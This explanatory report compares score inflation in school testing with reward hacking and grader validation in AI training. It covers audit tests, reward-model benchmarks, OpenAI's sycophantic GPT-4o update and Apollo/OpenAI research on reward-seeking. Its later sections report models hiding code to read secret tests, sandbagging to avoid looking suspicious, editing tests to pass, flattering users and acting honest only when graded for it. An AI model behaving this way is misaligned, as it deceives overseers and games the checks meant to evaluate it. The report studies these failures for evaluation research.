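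The index can fail to detect missing scores because, in the formula that Potgieter and colleagues give, a band with nobody left in it adds nothing. If the lowest band shrinks from 10% to 0.1%, it contributes 0.46, enough to pass the upper threshold alone. If it disappears completely because poor performers have stopped reporting, it contributes zero. The other bands' shares rise, which still adds to the index, but the increase may be too small to cause an alarm. Checking the scores against a list of who should have reported is a better way to detect suppression than any index.

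### Which checks work on reward logs?

During training, a developer can log every answer with its prompt and reward, so these checks take almost no extra work to run, though some need to be adapted first.

The topped-out test works poorly for reward models. A log may contain millions of rewards, so almost any gap between percentiles exceeds two standard errors. The coefficient of variation is meaningless because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If the average reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the coefficient is 0.5, but adding 18 to every reward lowers it to 0.05 without affecting training. The share of groups with tied scores and the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt are more useful.

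The stability index works poorly on rewards because training is supposed to raise them. If rewards follow a bell curve and the average rises by one standard deviation, the index is close to 1, four times the upper threshold, whether or not the answers improved. A developer will learn more by applying the index to features of the answers, such as their length or how often they hedge. Banks similarly apply it to applicants' characteristics as well as their scores.

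The formula can't handle kinds of answers that were missing from the original data, because it would divide by zero. For example, the earlier reward model that favoured padding had learned from no answers above 300 words, so the original share in any longer band is zero. The developer can instead count the answers that fall outside the original range. A rising count is a direct warning that the reward model is scoring answers unlike those it learned from, although they may still be good.

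For a grader that uses a rubric, the test makers' method is probably the most useful of the three. The developer scores answers to the same prompts at two points in training and compares how the odds of passing each criterion have changed. If the odds of passing most criteria double and the odds of passing "cites a source" rise tenfold, the policy may have learned to add citations that don't support its claims. Citing sources may also just be easier to learn than the other skills, so someone has to read the cited sources to find out.

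## How do independent tests expose inflated scores?

A developer who reads the sources that a policy cites gets evidence that the grader's scores don't contain. For a school exam, the usual way to get such evidence is to give pupils a second test in the same subject. Pupils who have become better at mathematics should do better on any reasonable mathematics test, but most of the gain should vanish on the second test if they have mainly become better at the first exam.

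The second test, called an audit measure, has the same target as the first, but teachers and pupils have little reason or chance to prepare for it. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the audit measure for their small ones. In American schools the usual audit is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of pupils and gives no scores for individuals or schools.

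Researchers mostly compare score gains rather than score levels, because one test may be harder than the other. If scores rise by 0.40 standard deviations over four years on a state's own test but by 0.10 on the audit test, three quarters of the gain did not carry over, which suggests inflation of 0.30 standard deviations. This estimate is too high if students really improved in topics the audit test rarely covers, and too low if the two tests are so similar that preparing for one raises scores on both.

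### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third graders in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. The district published each school's results on a commercial test, and it switched to a different one after 1986. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

The district reported scores as grade equivalents, in which 4.3 is the level of a typical pupil three months into fourth grade. In 1986 the median school scored 4.25 in maths on the old test. The score fell to 3.7 when the district introduced a new test, partly because the new test's national norms were more recent and harder, but it had recovered to 4.3 by 1990. On the old test, however, the median school scored only 3.8 in 1990, or 3.7 against equally recent norms. A typical American third grader scored 3.7 at that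 time of year, so the district looked six months ahead on the new test and average on the old one.

Teachers were still preparing pupils for the old test in 1986, so that year's score of 4.25 was probably inflated too. The later fall to 3.8 on the same test therefore doesn't mean that pupils had learned less than in 1986.

Pupils in the study also took a second test a few weeks after the district's test, and the study compared each pupil's two results. The table shows how much the second result differed from the first, in national percentile points.

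| Second test | Pupils | Maths | Reading | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another version of the district's test | about 135 | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| The old test | about 750 | −16 | −4 | −13 |
| A purpose-built test with other question types | over 600 | −15 | −7 | – |

The first row is a check on effort. Pupils might not try hard on a test that doesn't count, but they did as well on another version of the district's test as on the real one. That version had different questions, so they hadn't just memorised answers either. What they had learned helped them on any version of the district's test but on little else.

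The purpose-built test included open-ended questions, which are harder for most pupils. To allow for this, Koretz and colleagues first worked out equivalent scores using pupils in two other districts.

The evidence for reading is weaker. The gap between the new test and the old one was small, but the district's reading score had risen by only a month since 1987, so there was little gain to inflate.

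### Texas in the 1990s

Texas pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with Texas pupils' results on NAEP.

Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores on TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. Their NAEP reading scores rose by only 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for others, similar to the national gains. In fourth-grade maths, NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain, but TAAS scores rose even more. Low effort on NAEP can't easily explain the gap between the gains on the two tests, because pupils' effort would have had to fall over time.

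The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between black and white pupils, which shrank substantially on TAAS but grew slightly on NAEP. Some of this difference may have arisen because TAAS was easy enough for some pupils to reach the top of the scale, which holds down the scores of the strongest group. But this ceiling also limited gains on TAAS, so without it the difference between TAAS and NAEP gains would have been even larger.

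In *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, Haney uses a college-readiness test as another check on TAAS scores. Between 1994 and 1997, the share of pupils passing all three TAAS graduation tests rose by 20%, while the share passing all parts of the college-readiness test fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. This is weaker evidence than NAEP because the mix of pupils who take a college test can change.

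NAEP has no school scores, so it can't reveal whether TAAS ranked schools correctly. For that, Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after TAAS. These are some of the correlations:

| Pair of tests | Between pupils | Between schools |
|---|---|---|
| Outside maths and outside science | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS maths and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
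| TAAS maths and outside maths | 0.46 | 0.02 |

School averages usually correlate more strongly than individual scores because averaging removes error, and the outside tests followed this pattern. But a school's TAAS maths average barely predicted its average on the other maths test. This is decoupling as well as inflation. It would happen if some schools prepared pupils for TAAS much more than others did, and stronger pupils within a school could still score higher on both tests.

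The schools came from one part of the state and were not a representative sample, so the researchers were reluctant to generalise. With 20 schools, a correlation of 0.02 could come from a true value between about −0.4 and +0.5, but is very unlikely to come from one near 0.8.

An inflated score can still contain a real improvement, so none of this shows that accountability achieved nothing. Earlier in 2000, another team at the same research organisation, RAND, had praised Texas's NAEP results. The two reports conflict less than Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* suggests when it presents them as seemingly contradictory, because the fourth-grade maths gain appears on both tests. Education Next (2026) also describes a study by Martin Carnoy and Susanna Loeb in which NAEP maths scores rose more from 1996 to 2000 in states with stronger accountability.

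### How large is the gap across the country?

In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different tests. Jacob also compared Texas results question by question to see why scores rose faster on the state test, TAAS, than on the national test, NAEP. NAEP's open-ended questions and its use of calculators and rulers did not explain the gap. Differences in the skills tested and the question format explained it for fourth graders, but not for eighth graders.

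The fourth-grade TAAS gains could be inflated even if the tests measured different things. A gain that depends on the format of the questions is inflated, because parents who hear that maths scores have risen take this to mean maths in general. Differences in the skills tested are harder to judge, because Texas may have had good reasons to teach some skills before others.

A panel convened after the No Child Left Behind Act, the 2001 federal law that required states to test pupils, took the opposite view, concluding that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state's test. Koretz and Béguin criticise the panel for treating the design of the state's test as if it were the target. By the panel's standard, a NAEP gain of 0.13 would have confirmed a TAAS gain of 0.31.

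The average gap is much smaller than the one in Texas. The four states Jacob studied gained 0.08 standard deviations more on their own tests than on NAEP over two years, and Andrew Ho found the same difference across 26 states for 2003–2005. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimates that the gap grew by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years from 2009 to 2024. At that rate, it would grow by 0.25 in ten years, enough to make an average pupil appear to have reached the 60th percentile.

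A gap of 0.05 is too small to detect in a single state over two years. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade. Even if they were a simple random sample, the change between two years would have a standard error of about 0.034, and sampling whole schools makes it larger. According to reardon and colleagues, states' two-year NAEP trends have a reliability of only 0.45. They also estimate that the true trends on state tests and NAEP correlate at 0.74 to 0.83, so states that gain more on their own tests usually gain more on NAEP too. As a result, a state's own trend, suitably adjusted, can sometimes predict its true NAEP trend better than the NAEP figures, which can be unbiased but still too noisy to replace the state's results.

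### Why teaching drifts towards the test

Koretz and Béguin attribute score inflation to a mismatch between how much an element matters to the target and how much weight the test gives it. They define an element's test weight as the partial derivative of the score with respect to that element.

Suppose a question is meant to test algebra but presents its equation as a graph. A pupil has to read the graph and solve the equation, and the two skills are independent:

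Chance of a correct answer = chance of reading the graph × chance of solving the equation

If pupils can read the graph in a question 50% of the time and solve the equation 80% of the time, and the question requires both, they answer correctly 40% of the time. The test weight of reading graphs is then 0.8, and that of solving equations is 0.5. A gain of ten percentage points in reading graphs therefore adds 8 points to the score, while the same gain in solving equations adds 5. A teacher who wants higher scores has reason to spend time on graphs, even though the question's author meant to test algebra. Similarly, coordinate geometry had far more weight in a real state test than the state's standards warranted, because algebra questions often used it incidentally.

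When teachers shift lesson time towards heavily weighted topics, the results for each topic can remain accurate, and only the total is misleading. Coaching also distorts the topic results. For example, one test-preparation book told pupils that the exam often used the rule that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. A pupil who memorises this rule will appear to be good at plane geometry even if they know little else about it.

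Both responses depend on the test being predictable. Test makers make it more predictable by repeating questions to compare one year's pupils with the next. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, reports that in many systems 20% or more of one year's questions come from the year before, and that textbooks advise making the repeated questions a miniature version of the whole test. This makes old tests ideal for practice. Test writers also keep using question styles that performed well statistically in trials, so even new questions tend to look familiar.

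### Audit questions inside the exam

NAEP covers only three grades, doesn't run every year and can't identify which schools have inflated scores. Koretz and Béguin therefore propose self-monitoring assessments, which mix audit questions into the high-stakes test. Pupils answer both kinds of question under the same conditions and presumably with the same effort.

A content audit question covers something that matters to the target but is normally left out of the exam. A style audit question covers a familiar topic in an unfamiliar form, such as a downward-sloping graph when every graph in past exams sloped upward. Earlier research on the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for postgraduate applicants, suggests that style affects difficulty. Questions that copied both the content and the style of others were generally easier than ones that copied only the content.

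The hardest decision is when to add the audit questions. If they are in the exam from the first year, test makers can learn how difficult they are before anyone has coached pupils for the other questions. But nobody knows yet which shortcuts teachers will find, and teachers can study the audit questions too. Adding them after a few years avoids both problems, but if pupils then get 70% of the ordinary questions right and 55% of the audit questions, the 15-point gap could be due to inflation or to harder audit questions.

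Comparing schools can still help. If the gap is 20 points in schools whose scores have risen sharply and 10 points elsewhere, the difficulty of the audit questions can't explain the extra 10 points, provided those questions would be equally hard for both groups without coaching. An earlier study of Kentucky's tests compared new and reused questions this way. In three of four maths comparisons, new questions were somewhat harder, relative to reused ones, in schools with larger gains. There was no such relationship in reading.

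Another solution is to give both kinds of question to pupils elsewhere whose teachers don't prepare them for the exam. But those pupils may not bother with questions that look difficult. The audit questions would then seem harder than they are, and the test makers would underestimate inflation.

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016), by Koretz, Jennings and four colleagues, reports the first three trials of such assessments, in mathematics tests for three grades. The researchers wanted to know whether audit questions could detect inflation that earlier work had already documented. New York State's education department supplied the project with data and a chance to try the new designs, according to the federal grant record, IES's *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011).

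In many of the trials, the audit questions detected inflation. The gap between ordinary and audit questions was related to school poverty and to whether pupils had scored just below "Proficient" the year before. Teachers have a particular reason to coach those pupils, because a small gain would bring them up to "Proficient". The trials also produced some null results, and the researchers acknowledge "severe conservative biases", which made inflation harder to find. One likely source of bias is that preparing for the ordinary questions also helped pupils answer similar audit questions. Since other evidence had already established the inflation, the null results probably reflect weak audit questions rather than an absence of inflation.

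Few education departments have much reason to pay for such a test. As Koretz and Béguin point out, everyone in the system wants scores to rise, and an audit can only leave the gains as they are or reduce them. They conclude that the method needs either a policy change or an independent body with no stake in the results.

### Could lax security explain the inflation?

Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, argues that researchers have blamed the wrong cause for inflated test scores. In 1987 John Jacob Cannell, a West Virginia physician, reported that every American state scored above the national average on commercial elementary school tests. Others named this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. School districts bought and ran most of these tests themselves. Staff could look at the questions in advance, allow extra time,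 reuse the same test for years and mark the answers.

Phelps points out that all but one of these tests had no legal consequences for pupils, teachers or schools, so high stakes could not have inflated their scores. In Cannell's data, eight of the ten states with tight security had a high-stakes test, compared with four of the nineteen with lax security. Phelps concludes that high stakes tend to bring better security, and that cheating flourishes when security is lax.

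Part of this dispute is over the term "high stakes." Phelps reserves it for tests with consequences set out in law or regulations, while Koretz's group also applied it to tests whose results appeared in the newspapers. Phelps agrees that administrators manipulated scores to make themselves look good. Campbell's law would predict this even without legal penalties, because it covers any indicator used in decisions.

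Phelps's own figures don't support lax security over high stakes as the explanation for inflated scores. Phelps measures inflation as the percentile points by which a state's score exceeded what its NAEP results would suggest. Inflation averaged 10.6 points in states with lax security and 8.9 in those with tight security, a difference of 1.7. It averaged 11.4 in states with a high-stakes test and 8.2 in the others, a difference of 3.2. Phelps calls the measure rough, and with so few states, neither difference is strong evidence.

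The district that changed its test provides better evidence. If staff there had given pupils extra time or hints, the same pupils should have done worse on another version of the test given by outsiders. They did about equally well. Only about 135 pupils took both versions, and practice from the first sitting could have hidden a small effect. Still, cheating during the test is unlikely to explain a gap of 16 percentile points. Texas is less clear, because teachers gave TAAS to their own pupils and investigators had documented some cheating.

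Phelps also argues that coaching has little effect, citing a review in which courses for the SAT college admissions test raised scores by 0.09 standard deviations in verbal skills and 0.16 in maths. But the gap between state tests and NAEP averages only 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations every two years, so coaching effects of this size could explain it. Teachers also have a whole school year to coach students, rather than a short course.

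The objection is strongest against using commercial tests as audits. Nobody may be enforcing security on a test without consequences, so a district that runs its own audit can inflate those scores too. Phelps does not apply this objection to NAEP, because outsiders run it and nobody can trace the results to a school. Commercial tests can also differ from state tests in content. In one comparison reported in Nonpartisan Education Review, which published Phelps's article, the standards shared by a Texas state test and a commercial test accounted for only 61% of the questions.

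Locking up test papers prevents leaks, but limiting coaching depends on how the test is designed. Texas published its TAAS questions every year, and the next year's test closely resembled them, so teachers could coach pupils without breaking any rule.

### Checks for work that has no second test

A police force or hospital has no equivalent of NAEP. Van Thiel and Leeuw suggest several substitutes, including asking people outside the organisation, such as an ombudsman, community groups or panels of clients. Patients can report that they waited months for a first consultation, even if the hospital's records don't count that wait.

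Another test is to calculate a new measure from the old records, such as a percentage instead of a total. Suppose a job agency placed 800 of its 1,000 clients last year and 900 of its 1,500 clients this year. Placements rose, but the success rate fell from 80% to 60%. This test takes almost no effort, but it can't detect false records.

They also recommend examining the measurement system itself:

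- Do the measures cover all the organisation's tasks, and have they stayed the same for years?
- Who designed them? An organisation that writes its own can choose flattering ones. If the government writes them alone, it will learn only what it thought to ask.
- What does the organisation leave out of its reports, and why?
- How much does it rely on manuals for dealing with auditors? Californian head teachers could get booklets that helped them fill in the required performance forms acceptably.

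The answers can show that conditions favour a misleading report, but not that anyone has written one. Still, the question about omissions checks directly for suppression. The Dutch finance ministry advised other ministries to penalise missing performance information rather than poor performance, which removes much of the reason to hide bad results.

### When the audit starts to count

An audit measure works only while nobody gains much by preparing for it. If a government paid schools according to their scores on an audit test, teachers would study its past questions as they had studied those of the old exam, and the government would need another test to check whether the new scores were inflated.

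Neal therefore recommends two permanently separate systems. One would measure pupils' achievement over time and have no consequences for teachers. The other would judge teachers and avoid repeated questions and predictable formats. The second system couldn't compare one year's pupils with the next year's, but ranking pupils who took the same test is enough to compare their teachers.

Self-monitoring assessments can't separate the audit from the high-stakes exam as cleanly, because the audit questions are part of that exam. Koretz and Béguin suggest rotating several sets of audit questions, or giving them to only a sample of pupils in the first year, so that most teachers don't see them. Some adaptation to the audit questions might even be welcome, because if teachers can't predict what the questions will cover, the best preparation is to teach the whole subject.

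The features that limit NAEP's use also do much to protect it from coaching. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, and schools would gain nothing by coaching pupils because they never receive a score. If NAEP tested every pupil every year and published results by school, it would be a far more precise audit, but teachers would also have a reason to prepare pupils for it.

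## How do AI developers check whether a grader still works?

AI developers need judgements that training hasn't influenced, as their own equivalent of NAEP. A grader's accuracy on old answers isn't enough, because training changes the answers the policy gives, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

### Checks on the policy's current answers

The most direct check is for developers to ask people to compare the policy's current answers with its earlier ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in reward between two answers predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. Suppose training has raised the reward by 3 on every prompt. If the reward model still works, people should prefer the new answer 95% of the time. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, that corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.4, so people don't value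 most of the gain.

The rate at which people and the reward model agree on pairs of new answers is harder to interpret. Agreement might fall from 75% to 60% because the reward model has become less accurate, or because the policy's answers have become so alike that anyone would struggle to rank them. New human judgements also don't reveal errors that people don't notice or faults that they like.

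To reduce the number of human judgements they need, researchers often use a second grader that they keep out of training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained policies against 13 reward models and used another, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They repeated the comparison with a different gold standard and with a GPT model as the judge.

A second grader can reveal only the errors it doesn't share with the first. Suppose training raises the first grader's score by 2 points, of which 1 point is real improvement, 0.6 comes from flattery and 0.4 comes from a quirk of that grader. A second grader that rewards flattery just as much will show a gain of 1.6. The developer will conclude that 20% of the original gain was false, when the true figure is 50%.

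Fein and colleagues' five reward models all favoured a confident tone, so checking one with another would probably not reveal that a policy had become overconfident. A second grader with a different base model and different preference data should share fewer errors with the first, but the people who supplied the two sets of preferences may have the same weaknesses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that evaluation in general has this problem, because training and testing usually both rely on human approval and so tend to fail together.

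Developers also compare checkpoints from a single training run, looking for anything that changes along with the reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on a family of reasoning models, compares reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy scored about 3% higher on a mathematics test. This check works for features developers thought to track, but it won't reveal a bias that was equally strong at every checkpoint.

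Finally, experts can read the answers that score highest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes several cases in which the answers or the model's reasoning revealed something that the score did not. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its public report on the model's testing, describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone who read only the top-scoring answers could have missed this, so experts should also read some with ordinary scores.

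Developers who read transcripts can see only what a model writes down. In training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading, Anthropic's monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness about 5% of the time. A model can be aware of a grader without gaming it, but because that awareness can go unwritten, reasoning that never mentions a grader is weaker evidence that the model is ignoring it.

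### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after offline tests and a user trial had given good results. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

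OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, adds that the GPT‑4o update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

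A change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a plain one, and the users' ratings score it 2 points above. If the ratings have a weight of 10%, the flattering answer loses by 0.7 points. At 40% it wins by 0.2 points, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account describes a test in which OpenAI repeated the training without the new signal, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

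Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving each to different people, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

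The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because the two relied on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its A/B measures, and it had trained the updated model partly on such ratings. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and the A/B test will record higher approval. Testing more users would have made the result more precise without removing this bias. The expert testers' impressions were more independent, but too vague to outweigh the favourable A/B result.

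OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases and said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction more heavily when using their feedback. Sycophancy tests catch only a known problem, so the commitment to let experts' judgement block a release is probably more useful against unfamiliar ones. It will also cause some false alarms, since testers can dislike a harmless change.

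### Teaching a model that its grader and its users disagree

A policy that optimizes for its grader's approval and one that optimizes for helping users behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished between them by changing what models believed about their graders. They used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training.

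Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because models often recognise the setup as a test. In one example, a model decided to follow the user's preference because it expected graders to reward this. Højmark and colleagues instead trained the checkpoints on invented memos, articles and papers that presented the preference as a fact, using about 4,600 documents for each belief. The documents described what graders or users preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

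Teaching a model one belief at a time was also not enough. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership must support the law. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught each model two conflicting preferences and made a second copy with the preferences reversed.

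Suppose one copy learns that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, while the other copy learns the opposite. If the first copy uses single quotes 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both would have a gap of zero.

The experiment covered three coding styles and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Each pairing had two versions, so the experiment required 36 trained copies for each of four checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues measured the gaps on 14 coding tests and averaged them. The gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against all three other parties, with a calculated probability of almost 100% in each case.

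The growth was clear on short programming tasks, but on a set of coding tasks involving moral dilemmas, the probability that the grader had gained relative to users was only 17%. The pairings without the grader changed much less, though one of them, users against EU law, probably rose too.

Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its coding task only by breaking that promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

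| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. Almost the whole effect came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The model then became honest even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done at any cost. This is a serious problem for safety testing, because such a model may behave honestly in a test that appears to reward honesty but dishonestly elsewhere.

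The rise across checkpoints has other possible explanations. The documents' claims appeared more often in later checkpoints' reasoning, so those checkpoints may just have been better at applying them. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the claims correctly, and the gap still grew. But this check is weak, because on ten of the tests it left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers. Later checkpoints might also have found it less believable that users or company leaders care about quotation marks. When asked, they rated the documents about every party as slightly less realistic, which counts against this explanation, though a stated rating may not match what a model has absorbed.

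As the model became a better programmer, it might also have come to associate coding style more with graders than with users. Setting the grader against Python's official style guide would test this, but Højmark and colleagues have not yet done so. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself. A larger gap shows that the model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour more, but not why they do.

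The method did detect known differences between models. Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained it on coding tasks. Its average gap in the grader's favour on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The method was less successful with a version trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader over users on three of four tests, though less strongly than the original model had.

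If reward-seeking means sensitivity to beliefs about a grader, the evidence that it rose during this run seems fairly strong. But that evidence comes from one run of one model, and vigji did not find the effect in Olmo 3. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could treat a sudden rise in the gap as a warning that a grader is rewarding something they didn't intend. Nobody has yet tested whether the warning would come early enough to be useful.

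### Do reward model benchmarks predict the result of training?

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark of answers whose quality is already known. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, instruction following, mathematics, safety and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must score the only good answer above three others, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

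Scores on RewardBench 2 predict the results of best-of-n sampling well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose from 16 candidate answers to each question in a range of tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. This is unsurprising, because both tasks involve picking the best answer from a fixed set that has not been optimized for the reward model.

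The result was different in reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy against 17 reward models. When the reward model came from the same family as the policy and had learned from similar prompts, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Reward models built on a different base model often produced much worse policies, even with top benchmark scores. The comparison also used the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still have looked good. It therefore provides little evidence about which reward models can withstand long training.

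Other recent experiments also found only a weak relationship between a grader's accuracy and the results of training with it. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against their 13 reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4, and sometimes negative, even though they measured accuracy on the same prompts used for training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two graders that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The graders scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2. Reward rose steadily in training with both, but the policy trained with the lower-scoring grader kept improving, while the other policy's performance collapsed.

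Lai and colleagues trace the difference to the graders' reasons. A grader might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to someone who froze during a presentation, but only because the reply uses bullet points. A policy trained with that grader can learn to write bullet points instead of sympathy. On RewardBench 2, the grader that led to the collapsed policy gave unsound reasons for 36.7% of its correct choices, compared with 20.1% for the other grader. Across all the graders they compared, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.38 with the trained policy's performance. A stricter score, which counted a correct choice only if the reason was also sound, correlated at 0.92.

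The contrast between 0.38 and 0.92 depends heavily on the one grader that collapsed. Across the six other graders for which Lai and colleagues give full results, the correlations are 0.66 for accuracy and 0.81 for the stricter score. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons, judged whether each grader's reasons matched them, and scored highest when tested as a grader itself. Its score might reflect ability or a preference for its own way of reasoning, though Lai and colleagues did check its verdicts against human annotators.

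Shang and colleagues explain mathematically why a reward model's accuracy predicts so little. In a simple model of training, the push an answer receives is its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the best possible answer earns 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and all others earn −1. The average reward is about −0.82, so the mediocre answer gets a push 89 times as strong as the best one. Training concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training avoids this problem, but a benchmark would count that score as an error.

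An error about an answer the policy almost never writes also does little harm, at least at first. Shang and colleagues designed a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model scores the worse answers below the policy's current average. It usually predicted the result of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4. A developer has to recalculate it for each new policy, which a public leaderboard can't do.

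Benchmarks that closely match a reward model's intended use are better at predicting the results of training against it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports results for policies trained against 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while their accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%.

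Benchmarks for reward models can lose validity too. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less for other developers' reward models than for the team's own. They suggest that some developers may have been optimising for the original benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of training. Top models' scores are close together, so chance could have contributed to this correlation.

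### When human judges change their minds

Another grader, a benchmark and a user trial all depend on human judgement at some point. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o case says sycophantic models exploit quirks in human evaluators to look better without improving their answers.

People may also judge an answer differently later. A user might give a thumbs-up when a chatbot praises a business plan, then lose money and, a year later, regret following its advice. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in its first account, saying it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Asking users again after several months would help, but by then the developer may have replaced the model.

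Paid labellers' standards can also drift. After reading thousands of confident answers, they might start to see a careful hedge as a fault. A developer can check for this by mixing some old pairs of answers into each new batch, much as test makers repeat questions from one year to the next. Suppose labellers preferred the hedged answer in 70% of these pairs last year and prefer it in 55% this year. Because the answers are the same, with enough pairs the developer can conclude that the judging has changed. The repeated pairs don't show which year's judgements were better, and they can't reveal a bias that stayed the same.

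### How much of this can outsiders see?

Developers publish much more about which checks they use than about the results. Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o update as "relatively thin" and welcomed the second for detailing how the company makes and tests updates. The second account still doesn't report how many people took part in the A/B test, how the model scored, or what result would have stopped the release. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the tests were too small, measured the wrong things, or showed problems that OpenAI missed.

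Anthropic has also published some of its work on audits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which four teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit reward models' biases and hide this. Methods from the exercise informed later audits of production models, and Sheshadri and colleagues released a replica of the model for other researchers to practise on.

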